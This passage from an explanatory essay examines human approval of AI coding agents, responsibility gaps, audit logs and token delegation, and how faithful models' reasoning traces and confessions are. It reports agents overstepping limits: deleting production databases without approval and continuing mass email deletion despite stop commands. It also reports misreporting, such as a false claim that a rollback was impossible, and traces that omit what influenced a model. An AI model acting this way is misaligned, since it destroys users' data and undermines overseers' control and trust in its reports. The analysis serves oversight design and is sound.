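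The result also depends on her choosing at random which requests to read. Suppose the tool prompted her only for requests that could destroy data, and that one request in 50 could. She would get one prompt a day, and one in 40 of those requests would be harmful, up from one in 2,000. She could spend ten minutes on each one. This works only if the tool sorts requests correctly, and a tool that looks for deletion commands may miss it when an agent deletes data through another company's API, as the agent did at PocketOS.

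### Approving every step and never the outcome

Careful reading may not be enough either, because a command that looks reasonable by itself can be disastrous when combined with others. Suppose the booking company's agent is moving the clinics' data to a new server and asks before each step. It asks to copy the appointments across, then to switch off backups on the old server, which the company is about to retire, and finally to delete the old server to save money. An engineer might sensibly agree each time. But if the copying step skipped every appointment with an unusual date format, her three approvals together destroyed those appointments, even though the agent never asked her to approve losing them.

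The student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes this as a mismatch of levels. Users say what they want as a task, such as building a database, but the tools grant permission for single operations, such as running one command, and the harm appears in the outcome. A record might therefore show 47 approvals without showing what they would lead to. Huang applies this to the Replit and Amazon incidents, but it fits them only loosely, because nobody approved Replit's deletion and it is unclear whether anyone approved Kiro's. It is still a useful description of the approver's position, since she controls each command but doesn't know what the commands will add up to.

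Huang cites a Google DeepMind proposal to give an agent a task only if software can verify the outcome. Some coding tools now ask the user to approve a description of the finished result before the agent writes anything. For the server move, that description might say that the new server must hold the same number of appointments as the old one before anything else happens. An engineer could check that sentence in a few seconds, and a program could enforce it.

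Sometimes the person in charge has no time to intervene. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and came from a single command that nobody had approved. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody would hold the technician responsible. An engineer watching a fast agent is in a similar position, except that the delay comes from the time she needs to read and think.

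A stop instruction may not work even when there is time to send one. Huang describes how a Meta researcher gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to suggest deletions and then wait. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she shut the process down herself. Her commands reached the agent as more text to interpret, whereas ending the process did not depend on the agent. An undo period also gives people control. If Railway's 48-hour period for reversing deletions had applied to commands sent through its API, the nine seconds would have mattered much less.

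### Whether oversight is worth requiring

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of the algorithms governments use, for instance to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. He concluded from evidence of this kind that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt, because an agency can answer objections about an algorithm's serious errors by saying that a human makes the final decision. When the algorithm harms someone, the official who accepted its advice tends to take the blame, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green would require the agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed oversight, and then to submit both to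 public review.

A software company can make the same trade by letting an agent use an account that can delete production data, on the grounds that an engineer approves each command. If real engineers do about as well as Anthropic's testers, they will stop roughly one dangerous command in seven, which is too few to justify leaving the data exposed.

Green criticizes oversight that nobody has tested, but some forms of oversight work better than others. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. Many of the rejected plans were probably harmless and just not what the user wanted, so the 39% figure is weak evidence of how well people catch danger. It does show that users read plans and push back, and they can see from a plan what the commands are meant to achieve.

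Holding people to account can help too. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. A company might get more careful approvals if it tells its engineers that it will review their decisions, but probably not if it also expects 50 approvals a day.

Teams that build agents for business use seem to rely less on a person staying vigilant. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use, and interviews with 20 teams, all conducted between April and November 2025. Of the 60 deployed systems for which this question was answered, 68% ran for no more than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of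 the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the system) with strict automated tests.

The interviews describe other limits. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems with read-only access, so it writes a report and an engineer decides what to change. The same team hides the details of production behind a simplified interface. Other teams let an agent write only in a sandbox, where rule-based checks examine the work before it goes live. One team gives its agent the same permissions as the user it works for, as the booking company did. This protects data only if the user's own permissions are narrow.

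The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey is also nearly a year old, and agents now run for much longer. Even so, many teams with a deployed product were building systems in which a missed approval could do little damage, whereas many individual developers using Claude Code were switching approval off.

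Anthropic's article reports that people review badly, but it still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production. The advice makes sense if these reviews are rare and unhurried, more like reading a plan than clicking through dozens of prompts a day. Whoever sets up the work decides which kind of review it will be, and that person is often not the reviewer.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias thought that in some cases where the person supervising an agent had no real control and no way of knowing what it would do, nobody would be responsible. Ordinarily, he argued, the operator answers for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so can control it. That is no longer true of a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory.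 In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and the people running the building could not have predicted it either. Matthias called such cases a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to either stop using these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that existing ideas of responsibility could not cover them.

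Matthias's argument doesn't apply directly to coding agents, because they generally don't retrain themselves on the job. But nobody can write a manual that lists everything an agent will do with a shell and a set of credentials. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that learning is not the only cause of responsibility gaps. Opaque software also contributes, as does Bovens's problem of many hands, which is much older than AI. They also think Matthias described only one of four gaps.

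His case shows the gap in culpability, where nobody can fairly be blamed. There can also be a gap in moral accountability, when people cannot explain their own conduct to one another because they acted through a machine. The booking company's engineer is in that position when a clinic asks her why its calendar is blank. Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to citizens, and would be relevant if the clinics belonged to a state health service. The last gap, in active responsibility, arises before anything has gone wrong, when the people who build or run a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. The manager who let agents use everyday accounts may have assumed that the approvers would catch any mistake, while the approvers assumed that the accounts were safe.

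Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry most about how such gaps affect behaviour. If people can regularly and legitimately escape blame, they have less reason to take care. Victims are also less likely to get compensation and may blame a scapegoat.

### Who had control earlier

One reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for harm they couldn't control at the time because of a choice they made earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he hits someone, but people still blame him because he was in control when he started drinking and knew he would be driving home. Philosophers call this tracing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the same reasoning about a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians, and about a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.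 Such people, they write, "could and should have known better". At the booking company, tracing means looking beyond the engineer and her colleague to the manager who set the policy on accounts.

Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice requires that the person could have foreseen the result. Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often could not have. For the manager, it is enough that he could have known that agents sometimes delete the wrong thing, even though he could not have predicted that one would delete "bookings-old" on a particular afternoon. The owner of a dog that bites likewise doesn't need to know whom it will bite next. By 2026 the manager could hardly have missed the risk. Anthropic, for example, has described how auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs inside the company and from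 tearing down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs.

Matthias's knowledge condition is stricter than the standard people apply elsewhere if it requires someone to predict the exact action. If they only need to know the kind of thing that might happen, many of the supposed gaps in responsibility disappear. This argument for holding someone responsible is weaker against Crane, who says he did not know what the token at PocketOS could do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think tracing is more controversial when applied to a technology's developers, who have less power over managers' decisions.

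Another reply is that people can take responsibility for harm that was not their fault. A man whose gentle old dog knocks over a neighbour's vase will usually apologise and pay for it, and the neighbour would think less of him if he explained he had not been negligent. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose something similar for hospitals, which they call "shared responsibilization". The people involved would voluntarily take on some responsibility for an opaque system's errors, even though they are not strictly to blame. This gives the injured party someone to talk to, and a company could arrange it in advance by naming a person for every agent it runs. The drawback is that people with less power find it harder to refuse. A vendor can decline, while a junior engineer may accept blame she doesn't deserve because refusing would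 look bad.

Other critics think the gap is smaller than Matthias believed, or matters less. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges and buildings occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. They argue that society accepts that nobody is culpable in such cases, and could accept the same of AI if its makers kept the risk to each person as low as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who discuss this argument, agree that some gaps are tolerable but object that it assumes a settled idea of reasonable care. Bridge builders have one, but people still dispute what reasonable care means for AI. If engineers decide that by themselves, they may honestly conclude that nobody is to blame when the public would disagree.

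In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the dispute over responsibility gaps to a disagreement that predates AI, about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to attitudes such as resentment. Philosophers who think responsibility is mainly about who deserves resentment will find a gap wherever resentment has no proper target, while those who care more about who should explain and repair the damage will find fewer gaps.

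*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap. It distinguishes cases where nobody is responsible from cases where several people are, known as the problem of many hands. People easily confuse the two. Its example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had fitted no lights to alert the captain. Several people were responsible, though dividing the responsibility among them was very hard. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap, into "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

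The agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 look more like the ferry than the vehicle on Mars. Crane and Railway both had some control over the token before the deletion, but none during the nine seconds it took.

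## Whose name is in the audit log, and why do operators fear it?

Reviewers usually start with the audit log to establish who had control and when. At the booking company, the computer's ordinary way of keeping track of users put the engineer's name in the 14:12 entry.

When an operator starts work, she logs in with a password and a code from her phone. The company's identity service checks both and issues a token, a piece of data that stands in for her login for the next few hours. Her programs attach the token to each command they send. The database system checks that the token is genuine and that its owner is allowed to run the command. It then runs the command and records it in the log under the name in the token. Her name in the log therefore means that the command came with a valid token of hers. She may not have sent the command herself, because any program that holds the token acts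 under her name.

Engineers have long run scripts under their own accounts, for example to delete old files every night. This caused little confusion, because somebody had written the script and anyone could read it to see which commands it would send. An agent, however, chooses its commands as it runs. At PocketOS, the agent used a token that Crane had created for managing web domains, and a log listing only the token's owner would have shown his company as the source of a command that nobody there had chosen.

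### One deletion, logged twice

A company can give an agent access on an engineer's behalf in two ways, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, call impersonation and delegation. Their document, also known as RFC 8693, is an internet standard for swapping one token for another. When a program impersonates a user, the system that receives its commands cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the program keeps an identity of its own, and its token shows that it is acting for her. The same deletion might leave either of these entries:

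| Field | Agent borrows the engineer's account | Agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:12:07 | 14:12:07 |
| Action | Delete database | Delete database |
| Target | bookings-old | bookings-old |
| On whose authority | engineer | engineer |
| Acting party | (no entry) | cleanup-agent |
| Task | (no entry) | "Delete disused test databases", from engineer, 13:40 |

Most of the difference comes from two fields in the token. The "sub" field, short for subject, names the person whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" field, short for actor, names whoever is using that authority. To get a token with both, the agent sends the identity service one token that represents the engineer and another that represents itself. If it sends only the engineer's token, the one it gets back names only her. Jones and colleagues let each identity service decide whether to issue tokens with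 both names, so a company can follow the standard fully and still end up with the entry on the left. The standard also covers only tokens, so the database system has to copy both names into its log, and the company would have to add the task description itself.

The entry on the right would show reviewers that the agent sent the command, so they wouldn't have to take the engineer's word for it. They could also look up everything else the agent had deleted, whichever engineer it was working for. The company could also have given the agent fewer rights than the engineer has. If it had been able to delete only databases on the test servers, the system would have refused the command and the clinics would have noticed nothing.

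The engineer might not feel much safer. Her name still appears in the log, now as the person who handed over the job, and a manager looking for someone to blame could ask why she did.

Neither entry shows what she saw, understood or intended, so a reader can't tell that she meant to save money on storage and believed the list contained only test databases. Neither entry names the colleague who approved the list, because he approved it in a chat window. The company could add his name and the time of his approval, 14:05, but a reader still wouldn't know what the message had shown him.

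*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe et al., 2025) distinguishes records that a system makes automatically from records that need a person's input, such as the notes programmers write to explain their changes. A company could ask every approver to write a sentence about what he had checked. That would be some evidence of what he understood, but it would stop being so if he had fifty requests a day and began to write "looks fine" on all of them.

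Attribution gets harder when one agent passes work to another. Suppose a planning agent had drawn up the booking company's list and asked a database agent to carry out the deletions. The standard lets a token hold the whole chain, with the database agent as the current actor and the planning agent nested inside as an earlier one. But a system that receives the token must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a command. Their names are for information only, although the planning agent may matter most in a postmortem because it put "bookings-old" on the list.

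Those names may also be lost as a task passes from system to system. The standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the chain, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a draft that proposes some. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) complains that companies use the subject field for people, AI agents and ordinary programs alike, with no standard way to mark which is which. Many infer who is acting from the application's registration, which fails when several agents share one. His draft would add a label such as "ai_agent" to the actor. Both drafts are proposals that anyone may submit, and neither is a standard. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls each handover between agents a potential accountability gap. For now, a company that wants the entry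 on the right mostly has to build it from its own conventions.

### People who know they are on the record

Researchers have studied only indirectly whether operators fear these logs, which is a separate question from whether the logs are any good. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, and asked what happened when their organisations began keeping records about those systems.

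"Accountability capture" is when people and organisations rearrange their work around records that somebody may later inspect. The idea comes from Philip Agre, who described in 1993 how companies reorganise work so that computers can track it. For example, some employers log when staff badge in, to check that they are coming to the office. Some staff responded by "coffee badging", which means badging in, staying briefly and going home. Amazon then began to count only visits of at least two hours. Similarly, an engineer whose manager measured how long she kept each approval request open could open the request and do something else while the time passed.

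Of the 100 respondents, 22 said employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade it. Some employees changed for the better, taking documentation more seriously and being more careful with customers' details. But one respondent had seen colleagues alter records in bulk to meet their targets and change them back after the audit. Others described employees who became depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

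Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 nonetheless called the change positive. But a change can be good for the organisation and unpleasant for the people in the records. Sixty-five per cent of respondents said their organisations kept records to verify that a system worked or to find faults, but 47% said they kept them to monitor or improve staff performance, which gives the people recorded some reason for suspicion. An engineer who is told that a log is for debugging cannot assume that it won't also be used to assess her performance.

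The survey has clear limits. Chappidi and colleagues recruited people through an online platform that pays participants, and most had no more than five years' experience. Respondents described, often second-hand, what employees in general had done. The systems did jobs such as hiring, purchasing and logistics, and the survey did not single out people who supervise agents with access to production. Evasion can also have causes other than fear, and one respondent attributed it to colleagues who were not good with technology.

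### Answering for work they cannot vouch for

*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) reports that one of the costs employees at a Danish software company described was "accountability anxiety", the researchers' term for the worry of having to stand behind work they could not fully check or explain. The researchers interviewed 21 people at the company, which they call SoftHouse. It has about 1,200 employees and makes systems for public health, government administration and taxation. It had been promoting AI tools to its staff for about a year, most recently Claude Code and Claude Desktop.

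All ten software engineers in the sample expressed this worry, along with two of five senior managers, one of three testers and none of the three architects. One senior engineer had to connect an app to parts of two phone systems he did not know. He was relieved that Claude could work out how, but then worried about whether he could stand behind the result. "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong," he said. The head of a business unit worried about having to tell an audit team that she didn't know how an AI had turned a customer's requirements into a feature.

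These people mostly knew that they were responsible, but they doubted whether they could do what the responsibility required. Alami and colleagues therefore conclude that clarifying who is responsible may not be enough. A log that named both the engineer and the agent would establish who had delegated what, but it would not resolve this doubt.

SoftHouse made matters worse by trusting its engineers to judge for themselves what was permissible. It had no comprehensive policy on AI, and each engineer would answer for getting it wrong. A programme manager had heard colleagues say, "I don't know what I'm allowed to do, so I don't do anything." A test engineer refused to connect an AI tool directly to other systems because he did not want to get fired. This is the closest the study comes to an operator deciding whether to lend an agent his credentials. Another engineer hesitated to tell colleagues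 about experiments that might have broken a rule, and such reluctance would make a later postmortem harder to write.

An earlier study may explain why the worry falls so heavily on individuals. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, 2025) compared how engineers responded when colleagues or a language model reviewed their code before it went live. When colleagues did the review, engineers felt that the whole team shared responsibility for the code. When a model did it, they felt accountable to their own professional standards and no longer to one another. It may also simply be that, unlike a model, a colleague who approves a change has put his own name to it and will be at the postmortem if it fails.

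The SoftHouse findings bear only indirectly on audit logs. The engineers worried about vouching for what an AI had produced, usually before it reached customers, and only three of the 21 participants had handed multi-step work to agents. The company works under strict regulation and prides itself on quality, which probably makes the anxiety stronger. Participants volunteered through the director of the company's AI programme, who was herself one of the 21. All ten engineers mentioned the worry at least once, but that count doesn't measure how much it troubled them. It is reasonable to expect more of the same anxiety from someone whose agent can delete a live database, but so far that is an inference from a related group.

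### When the record becomes evidence

Whether the fear is justified depends on what happens to people when others use such records against them. There are two well-known cases from outside software operations, one where the records were right and one where they were wrong.

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to fetch the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. The hospital kept drugs in electronic cabinets that recorded what each nurse took out. Vaught typed "VE" but did not find Versed, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She used an override, which gave her a wider choice of drugs, searched again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Murphey died the next day.

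Vaught admitted the mistake straight away. Prosecutors charged her in 2019, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years of supervised probation. The evidence included the cabinet's records, which showed the override and the withdrawal of vecuronium. Vaught did not dispute the records, but she disagreed about what an override meant. She had told the state nursing board that nurses at the hospital used overrides every day, and that Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 in three days. A hospital official testified that the technical problems with the cabinets had ended weeks before the mistake.

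An entry like that looks damning by itself but may look ordinary next to everyone else's. The approver who lets through five harmful requests in a year has the same problem, because a reviewer who looks only at the disastrous one will miss the 12,500 requests around it. But Vaught had also missed the warning on the vial that the drug was a paralysing agent, so her case does not show that a log can convict a careful person. She also gave the injection herself, which puts her closer to the harm than an engineer whose agent chose the command.

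From 1999, British Post Office branches used an accounting system called Horizon, which Fujitsu ran. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office demanded it from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and sub-postmasters had little chance of producing any. Helpline staff told many who called that nobody else was having the problem.

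In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could create such shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts, sometimes in a way that made them look like the branch's own. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more through a special law in 2024.

Sub-postmasters were blamed for things they had not done because of faulty software and undisclosed access. But when an agent works through an engineer's account, the log records all its actions under her name in a system running exactly as the company set it up. Her colleagues at least know the agent exists and can look for its reasoning trace. If the review happens months later and nobody kept the trace, though, the log shows a deletion under her name, and she has only her word that an agent did it.

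Neither case shows how likely prosecution is. Most mistakes at work never reach a court, and an engineer whose agent deletes a database has more reason to worry about losing her job than about going to prison.

### The warning nobody heeded

Some logs also record when a person overrides a machine's warning. For example, a coding agent's automated check might block a deletion as dangerous, and the engineer might then approve it by hand. Radiologists already face something similar. AI tools mark suspicious areas on scans, and *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep those marks on the images permanently. The article also reports that fear of a lawsuit affected over 52% of breast-imaging specialists in one survey, making it their third most common source of stress.

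Bernstein's 2025 experiment on lawsuits against radiologists, published in NEJM AI, tested how such a record might affect a court case. It included a missed cancer as well as the brain bleed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions and told some of them how often the AI tool was wrong. Participants then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

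In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 73% did when the tool had found the bleed. In the cancer case, the figures were 65% and 79%. When the tool had also missed the cancer, 64% sided with the patient, about the same as with no AI. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI had found could be worse for radiologists than missing it with no AI.

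AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that participants were more forgiving when they knew the tool's error rate. In the brain-bleed case, the share siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49% when they learned that half of the tool's alarms were false. A warning from such a tool is weak evidence that anyone was careless, but jurors have to be told about the error rate. The same would be true for an engineer who overrode an automated check that had repeatedly blocked harmless commands.

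*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a follow-up with 282 participants, varied whether the radiologist looked at the scan once or twice. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly decided there was no bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault after a single look, made once the AI had flagged the scan, and 53% did after two looks. The second look didn't help the patient, so participants apparently gave credit for visible effort. A radiologist can claim that credit only if the second look was recorded.

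The participants read short descriptions, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors to argue with, so real trials may go differently. But hindsight probably works the same way in both settings. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once somebody has pointed it out and even a layperson can see it. "Bookings-old" was one of eleven names at 14:05, but by the time of the review, people would look only at that one.

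American studies also suggest that people in this position face less blame if they go along with the machine. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults cases in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI tool's treatment advice and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarize the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting the advice than for following it. If engineers conclude the same about their agents, a log meant to make them careful could make them more deferential and worsen the automation bias it was supposed to catch.

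### Who is worse off without a log

Operators have good reason to fear at least those records that put an agent's actions under a person's name, or that show an ignored warning without showing how many false ones came before it. But having fewer records wouldn't necessarily leave operators better off, because when nobody can check what happened, people tend to believe whoever has the most standing, who is seldom the engineer.

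The sub-postmasters won in 2019 partly because Fujitsu had kept internal reports of Horizon's faults for years. The Post Office had resisted handing them over, but once the claimants had them, they could show that Fujitsu, which ran the system, knew of errors that could produce false shortfalls. After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace the software's failures from the car's data. Without that data, the public would have had only Uber's account of its own software and a video of the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looking at her phone. Vasquez was still prosecuted, but the data made it possible to show that Uber was also at fault.

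The AWS engineer is in a worse position than either. A log that recorded Kiro as the acting party, who configured the role and who approved the change would settle much of the dispute between Amazon and the newspaper's sources. Amazon presumably has such a record, but the engineer cannot publish it.

So it matters who may read the log, as well as whether it is complete and unaltered. Horizon's records were used to convict people who could not see the underlying data, and later helped clear people who eventually could. A company can let engineers read every entry made under their names and keep copies for a review, and can state in advance what managers may use the log for. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of such records for watching employees. These would protect employees better if the company also promised not to punish honest mistakes.

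The booking company's approver has the most to gain from a fuller record. His colleagues know that he approved the list, so keeping his name out of the log, as he might prefer, wouldn't protect him. Adding only his name and the time would make him look careless. His best defence is the message as it appeared on his screen at 14:05, with eleven names and nothing else.

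## Can an agent's explanation of its own action be believed?

A good log shows which agent sent a command, but not why. After Cursor deleted PocketOS's production database in April 2026, Crane asked it for an explanation, and it wrote what he called a confession. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* prints the text. The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a storage volume in staging would affect only staging, without checking whether other environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requests them, and added that Crane had never asked it to delete anything.

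Reviewers could confirm some of this without relying on the agent's account. The chat would show whether Crane had asked for a deletion, and the project's settings would show the rule. A record of the agent's actions would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation. But only the agent's own words support the claims that it guessed and that it was trying to fix the credential mismatch, and a postmortem most needs these claims about cause.

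### Where a confession comes from

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. When Crane asked his question, that text would have included the rules, the commands the agent had run and some sign that the result was disastrous. A model can write a convincing confession from that text whether or not it guessed. If Crane had given the same transcript to a different model and told it that the actions were its own, he would probably have got a similar confession.

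Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that AI agents in earlier studies were sycophantic toward users. Gizmodo's writer doubts that a chatbot so eager to take the blame can assign it accurately, and would treat such a forceful confession as a sign that the user might have made the mistake.

The wording of the question may also affect the explanation. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes language models explaining the choices of a separate program that helped run an electricity grid. It points out that asking a model why the program chose an action assumes that the action was right. The researchers have not yet tried neutral wording, so nobody knows how much difference it would make there. "Why did you delete our database?" invites the opposite assumption, that the agent was wrong. A reviewer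 could start with plainer questions, such as which commands the agent ran and what it had found out about each database beforehand.

An agent's claims about whether damage can be undone are easier to check than its claims about why it acted. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he could not roll his app back, but the rollback worked when he tried it. Somebody should test a claim like that before giving up on the data. The agent also said that it had "panicked", which can't be tested this way.

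### Before, after and inside

A postmortem might use the agent's reasoning trace, its after-the-fact explanation, or evidence from the model's internal activity. These are produced differently and go wrong for different reasons.

A model learns to write a reasoning trace in training. Developers let it write at length before it answers and reward good answers, mostly without grading the trace itself. Each new word depends on what the model has already written, so the trace can be part of what produces the action, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the model doesn't have to write down everything that influences it, and it can make some choices without writing anything.

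Reviewers may also have little reasoning to read. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Only 11.5% of the recorded sessions contained any separate reasoning text. The median length of that text was 40 characters, which suggests that the recordings held summaries rather than the full reasoning.

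An explanation given after the fact, like the one Crane got, may be accurate, especially if the model can still read its earlier trace. But a reason that only sounds right will satisfy the person asking just as well as the true one.

A model's internal activity is the numbers it computes as it produces each word. Researchers record these numbers, look for patterns that correspond to particular ideas, and suppress or strengthen a pattern to see whether the output changes. This method doesn't rely on the model's description of itself, but researchers can misread the patterns or miss an important part of the computation.

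In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as children learn at school. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and to do addition separately.

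An agent could explain a deletion in the same way, by giving the reason a human engineer would probably have had. The booking company's agent said the name "bookings-old" had misled it, which is what an engineer would say.

The company could not check the agent's explanation by looking inside the model, because it doesn't have access to the model's internal numbers, which the developer keeps. Even the developer would struggle to do this for a coding session, which can run to many thousands of words. Anthropic said at the time that its methods captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that people needed hours to interpret the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

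### Planting a hint

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what caused the model's behaviour. It is hard to measure because researchers usually don't know the true cause, so they usually plant one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning trace mentions it.

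Miles Turpin and colleagues did an early version of this in 2023, with models prompted to write out their reasoning. They compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers. The feature changed the models' answers, but, as the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, the models did not mention it in their reasoning.

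Models trained to reason are more likely to report what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. In a 2025 Anthropic test, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

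*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is the largest repeat of Anthropic's test. Young put 498 questions to 12 publicly downloadable models, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. One hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the model changed its answer to the one in the hint. A Claude model read the traces from those 10,276 runs and judged that 69.7% acknowledged the hint. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

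These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's version, 59% in Chua and Evans's and 75% in Young's. Young thinks his hints were more explicit than Anthropic's and his standard for an acknowledgement was looser, and the model may also have changed between the tests. When he classified the same traces with a different method, his overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. So a company cannot rely on a published figure for how faithful its own agent's traces are, but it should expect some of them to leave out something that mattered.

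How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In Young's results, they did so 79.4% of the time when the hint came from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was their own supposed earlier answer. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

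If coding agents behave similarly, their traces may leave out the ordinary influences on their work. Suppose the booking company's engineer had typed "I think these are all old" when she started the agent. That remark might have made the agent more likely to delete "bookings-old" without ever appearing in its reasoning. Reviewers who read only the trace would then miss her part in the decision, so they also need to read all the input the agent received, including what people told it.

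Young also compared the traces with the answers the models gave the user. A simple keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young thinks the models suppress what they have recognised. Another possibility is that they left out their reasons because the prompt told them to pick exactly one answer. Either way, a reviewer who has kept only the agent's final message may have lost the more informative text.

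Agents don't usually work with planted hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without any. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument for each. Reasoning models still reasoned unfaithfully, though less often than other models. But all of these experiments used short questions, and none tested an agent deciding whether to delete something.

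### When the model needs to write out its working

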